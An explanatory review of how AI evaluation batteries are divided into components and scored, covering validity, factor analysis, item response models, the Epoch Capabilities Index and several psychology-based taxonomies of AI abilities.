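# Scoring the separate components of capability and risk in AI evaluation batteries

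## What an evaluation battery measures, and at what levels

An AI evaluation battery is a set of tests that developers, researchers or government bodies run on an AI system and interpret together. The smallest part of a battery is the item, a single question or task with its own score. A benchmark is a collection of items with a rule for scoring the answers, and a battery usually combines several benchmarks. Developers use the results to track progress and to decide whether a system is fit for release, while regulators and customers use them to compare systems. These groups often see one number per system, although the items may range from school arithmetic to breaking into a simulated computer network. Researchers disagree about how to divide a battery into components and what to report for each, partly because a system can improve overall while getting worse on some component.

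Every battery produces a table of results, which *Data*, a chapter by Stanford AIMS Lab in a textbook on AI measurement, calls the response matrix. Each row is a system, each column is an item, and each cell holds a result: 1 for a pass, 0 for a fail, a fraction for partial credit, or a blank where nobody ran the test. A subscore is the average of a row over the columns that belong to one component. A total score is the average over all the columns, or a weighted average of the subscores. The table doesn't specify which columns belong together, so the same results yield different subscores under different groupings. Because of blanks, two totals from the same table may also be based on different items. LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 competitive programming problems, has results for 72 systems, but only 88.8% of the cells are full because the older systems were tested on earlier, smaller versions.

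### From a single function to a research project

Items also differ in how much they require at once. Coding has tests at every level. Some test a narrow skill, some set a task that combines several skills, and some require a whole piece of work.

EvalPlus tests a narrow skill. In each of its 542 items, a system completes one function from a short description, and a program checks the result. CRUXEval is narrower still. The system sees a piece of code and predicts its output from the input, or the input from the output. BigCodeBench tests combinations of skills, with 1,140 tasks that draw on 139 interfaces to existing software libraries. SWE-bench is broader and uses real faults that users reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The system has to understand the report, find the relevant files and change them so that the project's own tests pass. PaperBench is the broadest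 of these. The system has to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, and graders mark each attempt against a rubric.

The higher-level tests look more like the work people want done, but they are harder to score automatically. PaperBench, with its 20 papers, is also much shorter than the other four, so one item moves the total by 5 percentage points, compared with about 0.2 on EvalPlus. Long tasks usually test a model together with its scaffold, the surrounding software that lets the model search, use tools and recover from errors. The Stanford AIMS Lab warns that an ability estimate from such a test partly reflects the scaffold. Failures are also harder to diagnose. A failed SWE-bench item doesn't show whether the system misread the report, searched in the wrong place or wrote a bad fix.

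### Ways of grouping items

The most familiar way to group test questions is by subject. MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, divides 12,257 questions among 14 fields. Evaluators can also group questions by the ability they require, but someone has to judge which ability that is. These groups can span subjects, since a physics question and a legal question may both require multi-step reasoning. Other options are to group by difficulty, as BigCodeBench does with its hard subset, or by answer format, such as multiple choice, a short answer that must match a key, or free text that a second language model grades.

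Tests of dangerous behaviour are often grouped by type of harm; HarmBench sorts its harmful requests into seven categories. They are less often grouped by step in a harm pathway, the sequence of steps that must all succeed for a particular harm to occur. CyBench, a set of 40 security exercises in which the system must capture a hidden "flag", comes fairly close, because its published data include scores for completing subtasks as well as for capturing the flag. However, the subtasks are steps towards solving an exercise and leave out much of what an attack on a real organisation would involve.

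A single item can belong to several of these groups. BBQ, a benchmark of social bias with 58,492 multiple-choice questions, includes one in which Maria and John often go to the gym together and the system must say whether John is strong, Maria is strong, or the question is not answerable. The correct choice is "not answerable", because the passage gives no information about who is strong. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that a biased system might answer "John", but so might one that reasons poorly. The same wrong answer would lower the fairness subscore if the item were in a bias group, or the reasoning subscore if it were in a reasoning group. The item could equally count towards a subscore for multiple-choice questions.

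### Constructs, reliability and validity

"Reasoning" and "fairness" are constructs, which are unobserved qualities that a test is meant to measure. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes evaluations that report an observation, such as a system's percentage score on a benchmark, from those that infer a construct, such as low arithmetic capability. Inferring a construct requires support beyond the score itself.

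Reliability is part of that support. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the systems rather than chance or testing conditions. If the scores of a group of systems have a variance of 100, and lasting differences between the systems account for 80 of it, reliability is 0.8. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* lists the usual ways to estimate it, including giving the test twice and comparing scores on one half of the items with scores on the other.

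A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* gives the example of a coding benchmark whose rankings barely change between runs. Its makers took the items from a popular tutorial site, and the top systems are those whose training data included that site. The scores are stable, but they measure memory for particular solutions. Validity concerns this gap between the score and the construct, which is what the test is meant to measure. The chapter adopts the psychologist Denny Borsboom's strict causal definition, under which a test is valid for a construct if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A table of results doesn't show what caused the scores, so in practice evaluators collect evidence for and against an interpretation.

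Much of the evidence consists of correlations, which are numbers between −1 and 1 that express how closely two sets of scores move together. Suppose five systems rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on test A and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on test B. The squared differences in rank add up to 4, and the standard formula gives 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8, a strong correlation. If the same systems rank 3, 5, 1, 4, 2 on test C, the squared differences from A add up to 26 and the correlation is −0.3. A correlation does not measure how high the scores are, so if every system lost twenty points on test B, the correlation between A and B would still be 0.8.

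Convergent validity requires tests of the same construct to correlate strongly, and discriminant validity requires tests of different constructs to correlate less. If GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (competition problems) both measure mathematical reasoning, systems that do well on one should do well on the other, and GSM8K scores should correlate more strongly with MATH scores than with scores on a test of common sense.

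Desai and colleagues applied this reasoning to 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They dropped eight benchmarks that separated the models too little or gave unstable rankings, and labeled each remaining one with the concept it was supposed to measure. BBQ's accuracy score was labeled "bias", yet its average correlation was 0.15 higher with reasoning benchmarks than with the other bias benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). This supports reading the gym question as partly a reasoning item, but does not settle the matter, because the analysis did not control for general ability, which may lift a model's scores on many benchmarks at once.

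Answer format mattered too. Desai and colleagues predicted the correlation between two benchmarks from whether they shared a concept and whether they shared one of three formats. The coefficient for format (0.275) was about twice the coefficient for concept (0.138). When they distinguished only between benchmarks graded by a language model and all others, format was the dominant predictor and the positive effect of a shared concept disappeared. A battery whose safety tests all use a model as grader and whose capability tests all use multiple choice could therefore show two distinct clusters largely because of the difference in grading.

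The formula for this problem in the chapter on validity expresses a system's result on an item as the sum of a part due to the construct, a part due to some nuisance such as sensitivity to format, and a part specific to the item. With more items, the item-specific parts average out, but a nuisance that affects many items in the same direction does not. Adding items of the same format therefore only gives a more precise measurement of the construct mixed with the nuisance.

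### Factors and item response curves

Dozens of tests produce hundreds of correlations, which researchers try to summarise with a few dimensions. A principal component is a weighted sum of the test scores, with the weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between systems as possible. *Factor Models* (Shalizi, 2016) describes the procedure as purely algebraic. If three tests are on a common scale and every pair correlates at 0.6, the first component weights them equally and captures (1 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3, or 73%, of the variation, so one number per system keeps most of the information in the three scores.

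Suppose a battery has two coding tests and two history tests, with correlations of 0.8 within each subject and 0.2 across subjects. The first component again weights all the tests equally, and it captures 55% of the variation. The second component, coding scores minus history scores, captures another 35%. Reporting only one number per system would omit a large and systematic difference between systems that are good at code and systems that are good at history.

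A factor is a stronger idea, an unobserved variable hypothesized to produce the correlations. In the three-test example, a single factor with a loading (its correlation with each test) of about 0.775 reproduces every correlation, since 0.775 × 0.775 is about 0.6. It accounts for 60% of the variation in each test, and the remaining 40% is not shared with the other tests. When a factor raises or lowers scores on all the tests in a battery together, psychologists call it a general factor. A good fit does not prove that the factor is a real ability, because different arrangements of factors can imply the same correlations.

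Item response models work on single items. An item response curve gives the chance that a system passes an item, given the system's ability and the features of the item. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the item has only a difficulty, and the chance of a pass is 1/(1 + e^(difficulty − ability)). A system whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* sets out two common extensions: a slope, which governs how sharply the item separates weak systems from strong ones, and a guessing floor for multiple-choice questions. Worked out for three items of difficulty 0, the chances of a pass are:

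| Item | Ability −1 | Ability 0 | Ability 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope 1, no guessing | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| Slope 2, no guessing | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| Slope 1, guessing floor of 25% | 45% | 63% | 80% |

If the Rasch model holds for every item, the number of correct answers contains all the information that the answers carry about a system's ability, so it doesn't matter which items the system passed. If the items' curves have different slopes and there is no guessing, a weighted count contains all of that information and the plain count loses some of it. Anyone who reports a plain average as a measure of ability is relying on the Rasch model, usually without checking it.

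Under the model, every item should correlate positively with the total score, so an item that strong systems fail and weak ones pass is suspect. The Stanford AIMS Lab reports that Truong and colleagues used tests of this kind on nine benchmarks. In the best case, human experts confirmed that 42 of the 50 most suspicious items were faulty, with wrong answer keys and ambiguous wording among the causes. AI evaluators can also estimate a system's chance of passing an item directly, by giving it the same item a hundred times with no memory of earlier attempts. Psychologists can't do this with people, who remember the question.

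### Capability, propensity and risk

Capability is what a system can do when someone sets it a task, and propensity is what it tends to do when it has a choice. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm in a particular setting, so it also depends on who uses the system, what they want and which safeguards are in place. One system may be able to write malicious software but refuse nearly every request for it, while another complies readily but writes software that does not work. Burden and colleagues, who surveyed more than 125 papers, classify performance, safety, and behavioural features such as preferences and tendencies as separate objects of evaluation. They also found that people do not always keep these categories separate in practice. Regulators checking whether a system is safe to deploy and firms checking whether it can automate a task both use the term "capability evaluations".

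### How benchmarks define what they measure

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of practice here. It covers 445 articles that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, drawn from 46,114 published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut the pool to 2,189, GPT-4o mini screened out off-topic articles to leave 522, and 29 expert reviewers selected the final 445. For each article, a reviewer recorded what the benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its makers claimed. On 46 articles that two reviewers coded independently, agreement was moderate, averaging 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the survey's percentages are better read as approximate.

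Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about four in ten articles had a widely agreed definition. Most (61.2%) treated their subject as a composite of several abilities, and 36.5% treated it as a single whole. Fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks. About half (53.4%) offered some evidence of validity, 35.2% compared their benchmark with others on a similar subject, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it is weaker evidence about the batteries that developers run on their own systems.

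Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers identify the sub-components of what they measure and score each one separately, though combining several measures of one concept can help when no single measure is adequate. Their example is GSM8K, whose creators attribute the difficulty of its problems to a mixture of reading comprehension and logical reasoning. The problems also require arithmetic, so arithmetic errors can lower the score of a system that reasons well. They suggest rating how much of each skill every problem demands, and letting systems answer with a mathematical expression that the scoring program calculates.

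Separate scoring of this kind is one of three main views about what evaluators should report. Its supporters want a profile of abilities that evaluators define in advance. Others prefer one overall score, arguing that results on different tests largely rise and fall together. A third group would report whether a system can finish whole pieces of work, or complete every step of a harm pathway, whatever abilities that takes. The three groups disagree about how many abilities the scores reveal, how much an overall score hides, how to combine the component scores, and whether evaluators can score risk separately from capability.

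## The case for one overall score

The argument for a single score begins with the fact that no battery stays useful for long. Most benchmarks saturate within a few years of their release, and some within months, so the leading models all score near the top and the test no longer separates them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both ace WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better than GPT. No single benchmark covers the range from GPT to o3. Averaging each model's scores on whatever tests it took doesn't work either, because the average favors models that took easier tests.

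A single score may also lose little information. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so someone who knows a model's overall score can guess most of its results. Reporting a separate score for each component would divide the same limited results among many scores, and each would be noisier than the overall score.

The most developed score of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built it from nearly 40 benchmarks to follow capabilities over longer periods than any one of them allows.

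### From many tests to one scale

The index uses a formula from Ho and colleagues, a team from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The formula is the item response curve with a slope, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single items. A benchmark with a steep slope separates models well over a narrow range of capability and then saturates.

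After dropping models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a mild penalty on extreme values. The program doesn't use release dates or computing power, so the rise in capability over time is a result of the fit, not an assumption.

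But many sets of values fit equally well. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves each difference C − D unchanged, and doubling them all while halving the slopes gives the same predictions. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1, and measured everything else against it. For the public index, Epoch AI shifts and stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

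An example with four invented models and two invented tests shows how models that took different tests land on one scale:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 82% | not taken | 1.5 | 140 |
| Q | 73% | 12% | 1 | 130 |
| R | 88% | 50% | 2 | 150 |
| S | not taken | 73% | 2.5 | 160 |

The easy test is the anchor, with difficulty 0 and slope 1. Since σ(1) is about 0.73 and σ(2) is about 0.88, Q has a capability of 1 and R has a capability of 2. P's 82% on the same test gives 1.5. Q and R also took the hard test, where Q's 12% requires α(1 − D) = −2 and R's 50% requires α(2 − D) = 0, so the hard test's difficulty and slope are both 2. S took only the hard test, and its 73% requires 2(C − 2) = 1, which gives a capability of 2.5. If Q and R are the two reference models, at 130 and 150, one unit of capability equals 20 points.

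P has a higher raw percentage than S, but S is 20 points ahead on the common scale. The formula predicts that S would get 92% on the easy test and P would get 27% on the hard one. P and S never took the same test, so the comparison depends entirely on Q and R, which took both tests. With real data, no set of values reproduces every score exactly, and the difficulty estimate is uncertain for a benchmark that shares few models with the others.

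On the newest and hardest benchmarks, nearly every model scores close to zero, where the curve is flat. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks.

### Frontier scores and forecasts

*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since moved to the top of the index. The commentator Zvi describes the two as level in *AI #195*.

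Leads of a point or two don't mean much. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. A model's score can also change without new tests of that model, because Epoch AI refits all the scores together as results for other models come in. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 in the same data and 162 in Lee's comparison.

The index is better suited to trends. Epoch AI fitted a straight line through the record-setting reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and found a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The most recent model used to fit the reasoning line is Claude Fable 5, from June 2026. Extended to 3 September, the line gives a score of 165.3, with a 90% prediction interval of 162.0 to 170.8. GPT-6 Astra, released that week, scored 166.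 This is one successful forecast over three months, so it only modestly supports the method. The same line reaches about 170 at the start of 2027, with an interval of 166 to 176.

A linear forecast can also fail when developers change how they build models. Ho and colleagues tested this by extrapolating from the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, and the line slightly underestimated the following year's progress. They estimated that growth at the frontier accelerated in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 raw units a year. Epoch AI later reported a similar change on the public scale, from about 8 to about 15 points a year, and warned that its estimates for models from before 2023 are highly uncertain. On simulated data with no acceleration, the method Ho and colleagues used to find such changes falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

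### How much one number captures

If models had very different strengths, a single capability value would predict their benchmark scores badly. Ho and colleagues compared predicted and actual scores using R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for. R² averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. The researchers had fitted their statistical model to these same scores, so R² here measures how well one number per AI model summarises existing scores, not how well it would predict scores on a new test.

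A comparison with results from outside the table is more informative. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues took the models with published METR horizons, used about 60% of them to relate capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, and checked the relation on the rest, where the R² was 0.85. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, gave 0.75 by the same method, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath's R² was higher, at 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a published horizon.

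The pooled score usually predicted performance on METR's tasks better than a single benchmark did, which is probably the best evidence for using one overall score. This evidence is weaker than it looks because newer models have both higher capability scores and longer time horizons, and any two quantities that grow steadily with release date will correlate strongly.

Principal component analysis gives a second estimate of how much the benchmarks have in common. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies it to the data behind the index, which by then combined 39 benchmarks. Epoch AI kept only benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. For models with several reasoning settings, it used the best score on each benchmark. It then applied a logit transformation, which stretches scores near 0% and 100%, and filled in each missing score with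 a weighted average from the five most similar models.

The largest component captured about half the variance, and all its weights were positive. The twelve benchmarks with the highest weights, between 0.19 and 0.30, included tests of science (GPQA Diamond), competition mathematics, programming and game playing (Balrog). A model therefore gets a high value on this component by doing fairly well at everything, as one would expect of a general capability.

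Epoch AI compared the other components with components from random data of the same shape to see which were more than noise. Only one was even borderline. It has positive weights for tests of computer use and office work, such as OSWorld (0.35) and The Agent Company (0.42), and negative weights for video understanding (−0.35 for VideoMME) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). It is called "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all Anthropic's Claude models, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

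Half the variance is a lot for one dimension to explain across so many tests. Some of the other half is noise, and some may be real differences that there is too little data to detect. Filling in missing scores with averages from similar models could also bias the result towards a single dimension, because those averages follow the general pattern, whereas a real test might have revealed an unusual strength or weakness.

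### A deep ability or a contingent one

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which scores on such different tests would move together. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it gets a model that is better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities that each take their own work to improve, and developers improve all of them because customers want them all.

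Benchmark scores look much the same whether a single ability drives them all or developers improve each skill separately. Suppose a developer has one team working on coding and another on history, using unrelated methods. Over four releases the coding score goes 20, 40, 60, 80 and the history score goes 30, 45, 60, 75. The correlation between them is 1, as it would be if a single ability had driven both. A principal component analysis would find one component with all the variance, but it couldn't distinguish between the two explanations.

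AI history has examples of each pattern. DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early language models learned to predict text from the web and then beat specialised systems at a wide range of language tasks. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes and runs code over many steps, and the resulting models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' spending on training data for particular industries may be stronger evidence, although it would also be consistent with training that generalises well across tasks.

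A more direct test would be to find an unusual benchmark that no developer had prepared for and see whether its scores follow the general component. Epoch AI sees two obstacles. Outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell which benchmarks are unusual for them. Benchmarks on which top models do badly also attract more attention, which creates a selection effect.

The answer matters when the score is used to predict performance on an unfamiliar task, but not when it only summarizes results on existing benchmarks. In the deep world, a high score is a good reason to expect success on the unfamiliar task too. In the contingent world, the score mostly reflects what developers chose to work on, so it could be a poor guide to any task they neglected. Epoch AI also expects progress to come less easily in the contingent world, because someone would have to pay for each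 improvement separately.

### What the number leaves out

Ho and colleagues state that no single number fully describes a model's capabilities. They chose the simplest version to see whether it would be informative, and they report where it fails. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the predicted score was too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted, and several Claude models scored lower.

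The index also has the faults of the benchmarks it combines. Ho and colleagues consider their collection biased towards mathematics and reasoning, and short of realistic, economically useful tasks. Some benchmarks contain enough errors to cap the achievable score. Outside sources often test different models with different scaffolds. Epoch AI adds that developers can train for particular benchmarks and may publish only flattering results. It runs its own evaluations and uses independent leaderboards to limit selective reporting, but this does not remove the effect of training for the benchmarks. Some evidence suggests that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, train for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the index would understate how far those models are behind the leading closed ones.

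The fit also depends on how questions are divided into benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would roughly double the weight given to its questions, even though the questions were the same. Ho and colleagues would prefer to fit results on individual questions, which would avoid this problem, but for many benchmarks only the averages are available.

Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, scaled to its general index. A mathematics score of 160 means the performance on mathematics benchmarks expected of a model with a general score of 160. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scores a record 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. The general index ranks Astra first, so a firm choosing a model for programming would do better to look at the software engineering index.

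A high position on the index doesn't show that a model meets any fixed standard either. When Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the organisation's standard for an employee.

### Four axes instead of one

A single scale fits less well when it includes people as well as models. Most people solve nearly all the abstract visual puzzles in tests such as ARC-AGI, but do little better than chance on GPQA's science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern. Because its slopes are positive, the formula predicts a higher score on every benchmark for whoever has the higher capability, so it cannot place people ahead of a model on the puzzles and behind it on the science questions.

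For this reason, researchers extended the index in 2026 to give each test-taker four abilities. Each benchmark has four weights, one for each ability, and the weighted sum of the abilities replaces the single capability in the formula. Suppose a group of people has an ability of 2 in puzzle-solving and 0 in science, while a model has 0 and 2. On a test that draws only on puzzle-solving, with a weight of 1 and a difficulty of 1, the people get σ(1), or 73%, and the model gets 27%. On a test that draws only on science, with the same weight and difficulty, the scores are reversed.

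The extension is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each ability instead of a single estimate. The researchers named the four axes after the benchmarks that define them most clearly: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. The best models score above every human group on the science axis, although the researchers think this reflects breadth of recall more than the ability to do science. Human experts are still ahead on fluid intelligence. People also lead on legacy question answering, but that is weak evidence because nobody has run those older tests on current frontier models.

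The four-axis version predicted held-out scores better than the one-axis version, which is evidence that the extra dimensions capture something real. However, it needed more assumptions. Only 6% of the table had results, about six scores per test-taker on average, and at first repeated runs of the program settled on different sets of axes. The researchers had to require that experts be at least as good as generalists on every ability, and add a mild expectation that each new release in a model family improves on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, mostly on the agentic axis.

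## The case for a profile of abilities defined in advance

Researchers found the four axes of the extended index by fitting a model to a table of scores, and named them afterwards. Supporters of a profile first decide from theory which abilities matter, then choose tests for each one and report a score for every ability, including those on which current systems barely differ.

Defining abilities in advance can capture some that a statistical search would miss. The ADeLe Team, which developed a method for rating test items by the abilities they require, points out that factor analysis detects only abilities on which the tested systems differ. If every model in a group scores about 95% on reading comprehension and 0% on remembering last week's conversation, neither ability will appear as a factor. A customer would still want to know that the models can read but can't remember past conversations.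 The set of available models also changes every few months, and studies of different models and benchmarks have reported one, two or three factors. Human abilities have a more stable structure, and psychologists spent decades building a set of tests varied enough to study it.

Supporters also want scores that explain failures. Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* that a model may fail a reasoning item because of weak reasoning, memory or attention, or poor coordination among them. A pass can also mislead, because a model may use a strength to compensate for a weakness. For example, a model with no lasting memory can answer questions about last week's meeting if someone pastes the notes into its prompt. A direct test of memory, without the notes, would expose the weakness.

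### Components borrowed from human psychology

Psychologists already have lists of human abilities, and the most influential comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory. CHC has three levels: general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and short-term memory in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities, such as induction and spatial scanning, at the bottom. Psychologists derived it from over a century of factor analyses of human test scores, and almost all major individually administered intelligence tests now follow it.

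*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses CHC theory to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) measurable. It defines AGI as an AI with cognitive abilities at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and divides cognition into ten domains. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces these domains to a list of 16 broad abilities by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, a co-author of the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues left out abilities such as smell, touch and movement because they wanted to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and limbs.

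Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), a team at Google DeepMind, draw more widely on psychology and neuroscience in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text, movements or computer actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions (keeping behaviour directed at a goal). They add two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, which each combine several basic ones.

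The taxonomy by Fang and colleagues, who work at Fudan University, is the most detailed, with 14 domains and 91 subskills in three layers:

- **Primitive:** perception, attention and memory.
- **Constructed:** semantic language competence (what words and sentences mean), pragmatic language competence (what a speaker means by them in context), reasoning, emotion, and theory of mind, which is working out what others know, believe or want.
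- **Integrative:** planning and decision-making, moral reasoning, metacognition, cultural competence, creativity and innovation, and social reasoning and interaction.

Fang and colleagues began with textbooks, and ten research assistants then searched fifty years of literature for definitions and tests. The team dropped human abilities with no counterpart in a language model's behaviour, such as fine motor control. They kept cultural competence and moral reasoning, which psychologists don't always treat as separate domains, because people increasingly use language models in situations where both matter.

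### Scoring the domains

Only Hendrycks and colleagues have published scores for real models on their taxonomy. They give each of ten domains 10 points, for a maximum score of 100%, and divide each domain's points among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction, 2 each for deduction and theory of mind, and 1 each for planning and adaptation (inferring an unstated rule from feedback).

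| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's total is 30 points higher than GPT-4's. Ten of those points come from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero, and 17 come from reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve. The totals alone do not show that GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage, which includes tasks such as recalling the name of a person it met the day before. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) disputes the equal-weight average because an extreme deficiency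 in one domain usually impairs a person's functioning as a whole.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks rather than provide a fixed dataset, and anyone can assess a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. The definition therefore stays usable as benchmarks saturate, but two assessors may pick different tests and get different totals. The published scores are a year old, and OpenAI has released much stronger models since.

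Burnell and colleagues propose a stricter procedure with three stages:

1. Evaluators run the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should each target one ability, vary in difficulty and format, and stay private so that no system can have trained on the answers. An independent party should audit the tasks and the results.
2. They give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education.
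3. They work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty.

The outcome is ten percentiles and no total. Burnell and colleagues treat a score below the human median on any faculty as a significant weakness. A system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real-world settings, but few people would meet that standard. The share would be one in 1,024 if the faculties were unrelated, and one in eleven if every pair correlated at 0.5 and the scores followed a normal distribution. A system that falls short on one or two faculties may therefore still have a better overall profile than a typical adult.

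So far Burnell and colleagues have illustrated the procedure only with invented systems. They see large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and are working with academics to develop private tests. Until those exist, nobody can produce a full profile of this kind.

### Planning in three taxonomies

The three lists share many labels, but a label may not mean the same thing in each. Hendrycks and colleagues define planning as devising a sequence of actions to achieve a specific goal, and they give it 1 point out of 100. Their sample item is to plan a 14-day trip with four days in London, five in Bucharest and seven in Reykjavik. Direct flights connect London with each of the other two cities, and the traveller has to meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. The stays add up to 16 days, so each of the two flight days must count towards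 both cities. The answer is Reykjavik on days 1 to 7, London on days 7 to 10 and Bucharest on days 10 to 14. GPT-5 received the full point for planning.

Burnell and colleagues put planning under executive functions, along with inhibition and cognitive flexibility. Planning is therefore one of the basic building blocks, which combine in problem solving.

Fang and colleagues place planning at the other end, in the top layer, because they think it coordinates several simpler abilities. People also develop it late and keep improving on difficult strategic problems into early adulthood. Their definition is much broader too, and includes framing the problem, gathering evidence, comparing options, managing risks and stakeholders, and revising the plan as results come in. A model could solve the trip puzzle and do most of this badly, so GPT-5's full point is weak evidence of planning ability as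 Fang and colleagues define it.

Other abilities move around in the same way:

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues | Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | 10 equally weighted domains | 8 basic and 2 composite faculties | 14 domains in 3 layers |
| Planning | 1 of the 10 points for reasoning | Part of a basic faculty | Half of a domain in the top layer |
| Metacognition | No domain of its own | A basic faculty | A domain in the top layer |
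| Speed | A full domain | Measured, but not a faculty | No domain of its own |

Researchers disagree about whether speed counts as part of cognition. Hendrycks and colleagues follow the human tests, in which reaction time and reading speed are abilities. Burnell and colleagues object that an AI system's speed also depends on its hardware and network connection. They would still measure it, because a system that fixes a bug in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours.

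### Layers and ability inversion

Fang and colleagues sorted domains into layers by two criteria. The first was whether an ability appears early in human development. The second was functional support, meaning that people typically use one ability when they exercise another. For instance, theory of mind supports moral reasoning because judging an action often requires knowing what the person believed and intended. When the criteria conflicted, they gave more weight to functional support.

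Many language models do well in the upper layers but are unreliable in the lower ones, which would not happen if they were organised like people. Fang and colleagues use the term "ability inversion" for a model that looks strong on tasks people regard as advanced but is unreliable on basic operations, such as counting and simple symbol manipulation, that people perform consistently once they understand the rules. GPT-5's scores follow a similar pattern, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories.

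An inversion has at least two possible explanations. The model may have passed the advanced tests without the ability they were supposed to measure, perhaps by recalling similar problems from its training. Fang and colleagues note that performance can fall when the rules of a familiar task change, which fits this explanation. Alternatively, the model may have the advanced ability without depending on the basic one the way people do.

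The layers can't be used to decide which explanation is right, because the evidence for them comes from humans. Fang and colleagues state that they did not independently validate the dependencies they propose. One test would be to train a model on a lower skill and check whether the higher skills that supposedly depend on it improve more than unrelated ones. Without such evidence, a developer who sees poor planning scores has no good reason to start by improving attention or memory.

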